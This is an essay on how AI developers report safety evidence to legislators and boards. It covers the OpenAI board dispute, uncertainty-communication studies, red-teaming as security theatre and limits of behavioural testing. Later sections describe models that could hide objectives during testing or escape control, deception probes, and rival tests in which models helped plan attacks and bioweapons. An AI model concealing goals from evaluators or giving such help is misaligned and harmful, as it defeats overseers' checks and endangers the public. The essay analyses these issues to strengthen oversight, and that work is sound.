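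Publishing a rule does not stop people from abusing it. A developer could announce that it withholds figures useful to attackers and then use the rule to hide figures that are merely embarrassing. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, raises a similar difficulty about elections, since voters can't judge officials' performance without the relevant information. Someone outside the developer therefore has to see at least some of the withheld figures and decide whether the stated reason is true.

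There are also good reasons to keep some discussions private. James Madison said that if the delegates who drafted the American constitution had committed themselves publicly early on, they would have felt obliged to stick to their positions. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that publicity made expert advisers at central banks less likely to voice dissent, because they were worried about their careers. A developer's engineers might likewise speak more freely about a monitor's faults if they knew that senators would not read the minutes. An overseer can let the engineers keep these discussions private and still require the developer to disclose the monitor's miss rate.

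### When openness misleads

Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent with the public. Unlike Sidgwick, he starts from how non-experts learn. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, sets out John's argument before criticising it. Laypeople who accept a scientific claim rely on two assumptions: that they should believe whatever meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough that scientists make a claim because it meets those standards. Most people who doubt climate science accept the first assumption but dispute the second. John thinks they judge the institutions by a false picture of how good science works.

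John's main example is the release of climate scientists' private emails in 2009. In one, a scientist wrote about using a "trick" to "hide the decline", and in another he promised to keep rival papers out of a major report. The messages looked terrible, but according to Moore they showed nothing like fraud, and much of the controversy came from laypeople who misread how scientists talk among themselves. More openness had made people less willing to believe well-supported claims. John therefore thinks that scientists may "well-lead" the public, guiding people to the best-supported belief even if that involves glossing over uncertainty.

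Moore thinks many experts already do this. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who said that his colleagues argue openly about free trade in seminars and then drop the caveats in public, to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

A legislator could misread an AI developer in the same way. If he saw a list of 200 failures that engineers had found in a monitor, he might conclude that they were careless, although a developer that has found no failures may just not have looked. Overseers who misunderstand what good work looks like can also make the work worse. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argued that fund managers do worse when they must explain their strategies to clients than when clients look only at the yearly returns, because managers who must explain their strategies choose ones that clients will find sensible. A developer in that position would have a reason to choose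 reassuring measures over effective ones. Prat's remedy is to judge experts by outcomes, but Moore notes, using the example of rising seas, that people sometimes have to act before they know the outcome.

Moore's best reply is that non-experts seldom judge experts on their own. They rely on what he calls trust proxies, such as elected representatives, newspapers and campaign groups, who have the time to look closely. After the climate emails came out, a House of Commons committee held one of eight investigations. Its members had to learn enough about scientific practice to tell bad conduct from ordinary conduct, but they did not have to become climate scientists. Citizens could then rely on their findings.

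This reply is especially strong against a developer that wants to well-lead a legislator, because he is the proxy for citizens who can't judge a monitor themselves and count on him to ask about it. If the expert steers him, she also steers everyone who trusts him, without any of them knowing it. Moore adds that well-leading works only on people who already trust the expert and don't know what she is doing. It therefore doesn't help with legislators who already distrust AI companies, and it can make their distrust worse if they find out.

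Moore also doubts that experts have nothing to learn from outsiders. AIDS activists who challenged the design of clinical trials did not reject medicine, and arguing with them may have improved the science. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall also rejects John's position as a form of epistemic paternalism, which means managing what people believe for their own good.

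Even if John is right about climate science, his argument applies to few claims about AI safety measures. The emails obscured a conclusion that a large scientific community had already tested. A developer's claim that its monitor works may rest on a few tests that the developer designed, and the miss rate is their main result. Hiding the miss rate would not lead the legislator to a better-supported belief. John himself says that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", presenting a claim as established because they want people to act on it. An expert who says "most" because she wants to prevent a law comes close to this.

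### What withholding has to gain

It is possible to test the case for secrecy on Sidgwick's own terms, by counting only consequences. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the expert expects that the legislator will require a second safeguard if he learns the miss rate, and that he won't if she withholds it. She thinks he would be making a mistake. Withholding pays only if

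pB > (1 − p)C + dT.

Here p is the chance that she judges better than he does, and B is the gain from avoiding his error. If she is wrong, withholding blocks a correct intervention, and C is the resulting loss. The chance that he discovers what she did is d, and T is the harm from the trust she then loses. Let B be 10, C 30 and T 20. C is larger than B because we assume that an unneeded safeguard wastes money, while a missing one can let a serious accident happen.

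| Chance she is right (p) | Chance of discovery (d) | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does withholding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 8 | 6 + 8 = 14 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 8 | 6 + 1 = 7 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 7 | 9 + 1 = 10 | No |

With these stakes, she has to be right more than 75 percent of the time even if discovery is impossible. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the threshold rises to 77.5 percent. p is harder to estimate than it looks, because it covers only the cases in which she and an informed legislator would disagree. Suppose she decides correctly nine times in ten and the legislator, once informed, seven times in ten. If there are two options and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree 34 percent of the time, and she will be right in about 79 percent of those disagreements, which is barely above the 77.5 percent threshold.

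The expert estimates every term herself. B looks large to her because her employer would have to pay for the second safeguard even if the law were unnecessary, whereas much of C would fall on strangers. She also has an incentive to believe that her judgment is good and that nobody will find out. If she puts p at 0.85 when it is really 0.7, with a 5 percent chance of discovery, she will expect a net gain of 3 and cause a net loss of 3. The legislator can't correct her because he doesn't know she has made the calculation. Luban similarly argued that even if only a few people are wise and only a few rule, it doesn't follow that the rulers are the wise ones.

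Repetition makes discovery more likely. If she softens her answer at ten briefings, each with an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance that she is caught at least once is about 40 percent. The gains also add up, so repetition alone doesn't defeat her argument. But a legislator who catches her at the tenth briefing will also doubt the other nine, so T will be larger than it was at the start.

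The inequality also compares withholding only with disclosure that leads to a mistake. She could instead give the figure and explain why she thinks a second safeguard is unnecessary. If a good explanation prevented half of the legislator's errors without talking him out of any correct decisions, then in the second row of the table she would gain only 4 by withholding and lose 7. A defender of secrecy has to show that it is better than an honest explanation, which is much harder than showing that it is better than giving the figure alone.

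### Does candour cost trust?

People who withhold information often assume that candour itself would destroy trust. If that were true, T would count against disclosure too. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text giving a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the estimate, some saw it with a numerical range, and some read that it could be "somewhat higher or lower".

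Average trust in the number was 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 when it gave a range and 3.51 when it described the uncertainty in words. The difference between the first two was small enough to be chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.58 with a range and 4.19 with words. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the numbers slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while verbal statements lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

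They also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9 percent, and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. The range made readers think the figure was less certain but did not measurably change their trust in it or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results with COVID-19 statistics in a survey experiment on 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*.

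In the online experiments, adding "estimated" or "around" to a number also did not make people think it was less certain. An expert who says her monitor catches "around" two thirds of cases has therefore probably not conveyed any uncertainty. She would do better to say "between 60 and 72 percent", if her tests support that range.

Admitting that a statistic is imprecise is much easier than admitting that a product has a fault. Petersen, Bor and colleagues came closer to the expert's situation in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). They ran preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance, on more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Participants read descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Some openly gave bad news, for example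 that it was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. Others offered vague reassurance, such as that its side effects were "acceptable".

Candour about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing either, and it led to less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. In a vaccine campaign, lower willingness is harmful because people who refuse can infect others. The matching result for the expert would be a legislator who trusts her more but still requires the second safeguard. She may see that as a loss, but he would have decided knowing the facts.

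Candour may also soften the reaction to later bad news. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, told 2,165 British adults in December 2020 about the safety or effectiveness of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw only a single estimate, while others also saw a range around it. The range did not significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Everyone then received an update that was worse than the original estimate but still just inside the range. People who had seen the range reacted less badly. A developer that gives a legislator only its best estimate will not have this protection if the monitor does worse in use than in tests.

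Other evidence is more mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes a study of environmental risks in which about a third of participants thought that giving a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40 percent did not think the government was telling the truth. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35 percent of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that scientists' and politicians' communication about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61 percent of that group felt that key information was missing, but 91 percent blamed communication they couldn't understand. These are people's own explanations, and the survey covered only people who were already hesitant. Still, it suggests that giving overseers more information won't help if they can't understand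 it.

All of these studies sampled members of the public, and legislators differ from them in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case for candour. A participant only reads one text and answers some questions, while a legislator can ask what a figure means, have his staff look into it, and call the witness back next year. He is therefore more likely to understand bad news and to discover that someone hid it. But he also has opponents, donors and a party. In the fourth of van der Bles and colleagues' online experiments, which used migration figures, people's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty. Those participants had nothing to gain by pretending to distrust the number, whereas a senator who wants to block a bill might seize on any admitted weakness.

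The experiments also report averages over hundreds or thousands of people, while an expert may face one committee chairman. The 2019 review found that, across several studies, between 25 and 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8 and 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The expert can't know in advance which group the chairman belongs to. That is a reason for her to explain the figure carefully, and perhaps to brief his staff beforehand, but it is weak evidence that he would overreact to the figure.

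## What OpenAI's directors were told about safety, 2022 to 2023

Unlike a single legislator, a board of directors can dismiss a chief executive who gives it a bad answer. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned to the job five days later. Former directors and executives have since described what they say he told them about safety reviews, some in interviews and others under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company. Altman denies that he was dishonest, and no court has decided who is right.

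### A board above the company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board controlled that company, and the directors owed their loyalty to the mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought this structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom.

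By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were McCauley, Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. They knew a good deal about AI, but they didn't build or test the models.

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, also had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed powerful new models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. A director who couldn't judge a model could at least ask whether this committee had approved it.

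### Allegations in interviews and the press

Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) reports Toner's fullest early account, which she gave on a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible for the board to know how well those safety processes were working". She also said that nobody told the board about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022 and that the directors found out on Twitter.

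The alleged failure to tell the board about ChatGPT is easier to excuse than the alleged false statements about safety processes. OpenAI launched the chatbot quietly, and outside software developers had been using a version of the underlying model since March, so management may honestly have thought the release too minor for the board. Whether the omission was material depends partly on what else management brought to the directors and whether the directors had asked to hear about new products. A false statement about a safety review is different because the person making it has already decided that the subject is worth the board's attention.

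*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises part of a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who relied on insiders' accounts. In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told the directors that the safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also reportedly failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. According to Windows Central, the test took place before OpenAI released the model.

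*OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, lists further claims from Hagey's reporting, including that Altman tried to get Toner off the board by falsely telling Sutskever that McCauley wanted her to leave. If that is true, he was trying to remove the director who had checked his account of the approvals. The claim isn't directly about safety, but removing her would have made such checks less likely.

### Testimony under oath

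The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Jurors watched depositions that lawyers had recorded in 2025 with Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

The most specific sworn claim about a safety review comes from Murati, who testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety committee. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, which relays a report by The Verge. In Hagey's account, as thezvi summarises it, the model was GPT-4 Turbo and the company's head lawyer denied saying this. Murati was an executive, so her testimony is evidence of what Altman told a colleague who understood the technology, and only indirect evidence of what he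 told the directors.

Toner testified that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single event. She said the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley spoke of lies and repeated crises, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Sutskever confirmed in his testimony that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

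Another former director, Shivon Zilis, supported Toner's account of ChatGPT's release. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026).

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI, told the jury about the GPT-4 test in India. She also said she had worried about the directors who joined after Altman's return because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

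Many of these witnesses had reasons to dislike Altman or to help Musk, who owns a rival AI company. Toner and McCauley had left the board after losing their fight with Altman, Murati now runs a competing start-up, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. According to thezvi's summary, Sutskever's examples came largely with screenshots from Murati's messages, and the board relied heavily on both of them. Sutskever's memo therefore corroborates Murati's testimony less than a separate investigation would have. However, the directors knew firsthand how they had learned about ChatGPT, and Toner reportedly discovered the missing approvals herself.

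Some of the testimony also went against what the witnesses had wanted. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart, and Sutskever signed the letter asking for his return. Both could have supported him while doubting his honesty, but their support makes revenge alone a less convincing explanation for their testimony.

### What Altman and OpenAI replied

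On the witness stand, Altman disputed the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

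Toner conceded on the podcast that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident. He might, for instance, have confused the enhancements that the committee had approved with those still waiting for a decision. Such a mistake would be weak evidence of lying on its own, but stronger evidence if it were one of several that all made the reviews look more thorough than they were. A director can notice that pattern only if she keeps a record of what he said and later learns what happened.

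Bret Taylor, who became board chair after the dispute, responded in 2024 to Toner's remarks on the podcast. He said an independent review had found that the old board's decision was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". He added that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review, and OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, and the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

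Altman's critics largely agree with Taylor about why the board acted. thezvi, who thinks the firing was justified, rejects the story that the directors acted on fears about AI safety. Murati reportedly said that safety was not her main concern either. She objected to Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But Taylor's statement doesn't rebut Toner's claim about safety processes. A chief executive could misreport the reviews of a safe product, and directors who dismissed him for it would be acting because of his dishonesty, not because of any danger from the product.

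The directors also hurt their own position by withholding information. They gave the public almost no explanation for the firing, and according to thezvi they did not explain it even to Murati, whom they had asked to take over as chief executive. They were apparently trying to avoid exposing her as a source. Murati pressed them for a justification, and most employees sided with Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it needed the staff to accept the decision and had given them little reason to do so.

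### A verdict about dates

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriched themselves. Early in the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026), and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that jurors never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

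The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what the former directors said. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether they were right, because the legal claims were about what OpenAI's leaders had done with a charity's assets. A jury could have decided those claims without considering how many enhancements the safety committee had approved.

### Checking whether a review took place

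David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was one of Musk's expert witnesses. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and he replied that he didn't need to know about it to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

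Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000, but he seems right on this point. An outside director cannot test a claim that the enhancements are safe, but she can check a claim that the committee approved them by reading the minutes or asking a committee member. In Goldman's terms, the claim about approval is exoteric, or at least becomes so once she has access to the records. Toner reportedly found the discrepancy this way, without having to evaluate GPT-4.

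A director relies on such facts because a committee of people who understand the models has done the judging for her. If she wrongly believes that it has, she will be far too confident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one proposed enhancement in ten has a serious fault. The committee rejects 80 percent of the faulty ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the sound ones. An enhancement that it approves then has only a 2.4 percent chance of being faulty, while one that it has never reviewed still has a 10 percent chance. If the faults are independent, the risk from releasing all three enhancements depends on what the committee did:

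| What the committee did | Chance that at least one of the three is faulty |
|---|---|
| Approved all three | 7% |
| Approved one, never reviewed the other two | 21% |
| Approved one, rejected the other two | 73% |

A director who hears "all three approved" will put the risk at 7 percent in every row. According to the published accounts, the committee had approved only one. The accounts do not make clear whether it had rejected the other two or not yet considered them. Either way, the true number was material, because a reasonable director could have asked to delay the other two.

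The example assumes that the committee is good at finding faults, which Toner's testimony gives some reason to doubt. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If a committee rejected one enhancement in ten more or less at random, a director would learn nothing from its approval, and the risk would be 27 percent in every row. A director who didn't know this would still feel safer when truthfully told that the committee had approved all three, so the committee would be a reassuring measure.

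A director can confirm that a review took place without knowing whether it was any good. She can learn more about its quality, without becoming an engineer, by asking how often the committee has said no, whether it has ever delayed a release that the company wanted, and whether faults turned up later in models it had approved. All of this depends on an accurate record. If she believes that the committee reviewed models it never saw, she may blame it for failures it had no chance to prevent, or credit it with successes that were only luck.

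For a non-expert, false information about the review process can do more harm than false information about a model. A working review may still catch an engineer's overstatement of a model's safety, but if the chief executive misreports the review itself, outside directors may have no other source of information. Toner said that by the end, all four directors who voted to fire Altman had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". This left them worse off than directors who lacked a report, because they also had to doubt the reports they already had.

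### What the law asks of directors

American company law has long dealt with boards that know too little. OpenAI and many other large American organisations operate under the law of Delaware, where a court in *Caremark* (1996) considered a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over improper payments to doctors. The court said that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting the information they need. It also warned that shareholders would find it extremely hard to win a claim that directors had failed in this duty.

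*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It reasoned that food safety was essential to an ice-cream company, so the directors had to make their own effort to hear about it, even though the company had to follow food regulations and managers talked to the board about operations in general.

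The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI developer whose stated mission is to build the technology safely. The fit is imperfect because OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, and state attorneys general usually police charities instead. A larger difficulty is that *Caremark* and *Marchand* concern boards that failed to set up a reporting system or ignored its reports. Delaware law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A board that asks whether the committee approved a model and believes a false answer may therefore still have met its legal duty.

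In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers have duties too, including reporting serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. But a lawsuit over a missing report usually comes after the damage. It would be more useful for the safety committee to send its decisions straight to the directors, listing each model, the date and the result but keeping the engineers' discussions private. If OpenAI's directors had received such a list in the winter of 2022, they would very likely have caught an incorrect claim about three approvals during the meeting.

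### Boeing and the regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down when sensors indicated that it was too high. Boeing at first told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS would operate only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. Engineers later extended it to much lower speeds, including just after take-off.

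In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of this change in 2016 and had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The group then removed all mention of MCAS from its report, so American airlines' manuals and training materials did not describe it. Boeing had a commercial interest in light training requirements, because airlines save money when their pilots don't need simulator time. MCAS activated wrongly before crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

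The FAA group understood aircraft but still decided wrongly, because it had an outdated description of how MCAS worked. The description was accurate when Boeing first gave it, but Boeing deceived the group by letting it keep relying on that description when nobody had told it that the system had changed.

In 2021 a Delaware court, applying *Marchand*, allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers had no regular duty to report on it. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, could ask about a safety committee, and one of them reportedly checked what it had approved.

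The comparison fails in other ways. Boeing admitted its employees' deception, while Altman denies being dishonest and no court has ruled on the claims against him. Boeing's employees misled a government agency about what a system did, whereas the central allegation at OpenAI is that the chief executive misled his own board about whether a committee had reviewed a system. Other Boeing staff had told a different part of the FAA about the change to MCAS, so the agency had the information even though its training group did not. Nobody has shown that the disputed GPT-4 enhancements injured anyone. Investigators could trace the missing training material to what the FAA group hadn't been told, but it is much harder to say what OpenAI's directors would have done in 2022 if they had known that the committee had approved only one of the three enhancements.

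## Red-teaming as reassurance, and a government's own test

Overseers can take too much comfort from a safety procedure, but comfort is sometimes worth providing. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, defended some measures that mainly reassure people, although he had often attacked such measures. He had visited a hospital where every newborn wore a radio ankle tag that set off an alarm if anyone carried the baby out of the maternity ward. The United States had about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, with about 4 million births a year, so a baby's chance of abduction was roughly 1 in 375,000, compared with a 1 in 145 chance of dying in infancy. Schneier concluded that the tags were mostly meant to reassure mothers, who had to let staff take their babies away for tests.

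Schneier calls this security theatre, meaning security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". He thinks people make sensible decisions about security when they feel roughly as safe as they are. The mothers were more afraid than they needed to be, and a cheap tag brought their feelings closer to the facts. He thought the seals that drug companies put on medicine bottles after some famous poisonings in the 1980s did the same, although a poisoner with a syringe could get past them. He even approved of posting soldiers with unloaded guns in American airports after the September 11 attacks.

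Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes a stricter definition he gave two years later, under which theatre does nothing to improve security. The hospital tags may not meet that definition, because VeriChip, whose company group sold such a system, said the system had stopped an abduction at a hospital in Charlotte, North Carolina, though Shostack + Friends' *No Child Left Untagged* (2005) remarked that the story read like a press release. A measure can do some good and still exist mainly to reassure people. That possibility matters for red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system fail or misbehave, as an adversary would.

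### Who could know that the fear is excessive

Schneier's defence works only if the danger is small and people fear it more than the evidence warrants. The measure must also raise their confidence to the right level and no further, and be cheap enough that nobody gives up real protection to pay for it.

The tags could meet these conditions because abductions are hard to miss and someone had counted them. Feeling calm also did a mother no harm, whereas a legislator who is wrongly reassured may leave out a safeguard that the public needs.

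Nobody has a comparable count for the dangers that most worry AI's overseers, such as a chatbot helping someone plan a mass killing. Developers know more than anyone about how people use their models, but it takes a lot of evidence to show that something is as rare as infant abduction. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence level that the probability of a failure is below 1 in 375,000, a developer would need more than 1.1 million trials without one. It could run that many automated tests, but it would also have to know that they resembled what real attackers do.

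A developer may still be right that a legislator is too frightened. If it has evidence of this, it can show him, as Schneier did by printing the abduction figures. Without evidence, it doesn't know that the danger is small, and it can't use Schneier's defence.

Schneier also gave a legal reason for the tags, which was that they protected hospitals from lawsuits even if they did little to protect babies. If a baby were abducted from a hospital without tags, a jury that saw the weeping mother might find against the hospital, even if it had rightly judged the tags a waste of money. A developer that red-teams its models can likewise point to the tests after an accident, whether or not they found anything. Schneier warned that politicians and corporations usually use security theatre to avoid the hard work of making people secure.

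### What "red-teaming" covered

The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled Soviet behaviour. By 2023 the practice had become central to American AI policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether the practice was defined clearly enough to base rules on.

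Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises from the early years of chatbots. Anthropic had run two on versions of Claude, Microsoft one on Bing Chat, OpenAI one on GPT-4 and DeepMind one on a model called Gopher. The sixth was a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where people attacked several companies' models. They also surveyed the research literature and read the comments that companies and others had sent to the US standards agency, NIST.

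They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, how to organise it or what would count as success. Some companies tested once, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Some looked for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour, which each tester could interpret differently. The testers might be specialists, members of the public or other language models.

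The choice of testers affected what they found. Members of the public usually had a time limit, and some kept returning to whichever subject most easily produced a bad answer, so harder subjects could go untested. Specialists had more time and explored different risks in more depth. When language models did the testing, the software that judged the answers was trained on existing collections of offensive text, so it could detect only certain kinds of offence.

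Companies also varied widely in how much they published. In three of the six cases they gave examples of the harmful behaviour testers had found, and in one of those they released the full set of 38,961 attacks. They had no standard for what to report. They withheld the details of tests concerning national security as too sensitive.

A legislator who hears that a company has red-teamed its model can't tell whether biologists worked on it with no deadline or strangers tried it for an hour, because either would make the statement true. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater", and that public talk about it did more to "assuage regulators" than to provide a concrete solution.

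Their evidence for this is limited. They found their cases by searching for news and public reports, and they accept that companies may test more thoroughly in private. They showed that the public descriptions were too vague to justify much confidence, but not that the tests were poor or that companies meant to mislead anyone. The models they studied are also long out of date.

Their practical proposal, a list of questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise, has aged better. An overseer with no technical training could put most of the questions to a developer. Which version of the model did you test, and for what danger? Who tested it, how long did they have, and did they have the resources a real attacker would have? What did they find, who may read the report, and who is responsible for fixing the faults? A senator could learn a good deal from an answer such as "We tested an earlier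 version for two days."

### Faults that testers found

Red-teaming is harder to dismiss as theatre when the testers work for a competitor. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons, with little resistance. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were more vulnerable than its own to certain methods of bypassing safeguards. In tests for made-up answers, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time.

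Rivals have a motive to exaggerate each other's faults, and both companies warned that artificial tests may not reflect ordinary use. But Anthropic also reported that o3, another OpenAI model, did better on the safety tests than Anthropic's own models, a result it had nothing obvious to gain by publishing. These testers provided much more than reassurance, because they found specific problems that a company could try to fix.

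Testers who find a fault have shown that it exists, but it is less clear what an overseer should conclude when testers find none.

### What a passed test is worth

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that passing a red-teaming test tells us very little about the most serious dangers. By behavioural assurance they mean evidence from what a model does, including red-teaming. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, for instance, or won't escape human control. But a model that conceals a hidden objective during testing will leave the same record as a model that never had one, and more tests of the same kind won't tell them apart.

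They compared 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, with the access that outside testers normally get. In all seven they examined most closely, that access was insufficient for at least one of the safety claims involved. They accept current testing as good evidence for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased against some group or can perform a particular task, and they don't call it fraudulent.

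Their logic is sound for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but if a model sometimes reveals it, a passed test is some evidence, though weak, that there is no hidden objective. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one would always pass. If the tests would catch half of the models that had one, a pass should lower the overseer's estimate to about 5 percent. If they would catch nine in ten, it should fall to about 1 percent. The estimate should stay at 10 percent only if the tests would catch none.

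Usually nobody knows which of these figures applies. Researchers can learn something about this by training models with hidden objectives and asking other people to find those objectives. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind contest in which teams that could use tools for examining a model's internal workings did materially better than a team without access to the model's data. A developer that says its model passed a test for hidden objectives could also report how often the same test caught models trained to have them.

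The word "demands" in their title is also a little strong. They acknowledge that a company can often satisfy these laws with its own documents and procedures, even if no outsider could confirm its claims. In those cases the law may require only a report, and the mistake happens when a reader treats that report as proof.

Seth and Sankarapu also want outside testers to look inside models, though they say the methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. One method is a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In work they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If only one response in a thousand were deceptive, the probe would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. Researchers also measured those rates on scenarios they had chosen,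 so an overseer would need to ask how well the scenarios matched real deception.

Their argument applies less to people deliberately misusing AI. If a chatbot gives someone a plan for an attack, the plan shows what the chatbot can do, so nobody needs to know whether it was hiding anything. In 2026 the US Congress's investigators tested for this kind of misuse.

### Four chatbots and two scenarios

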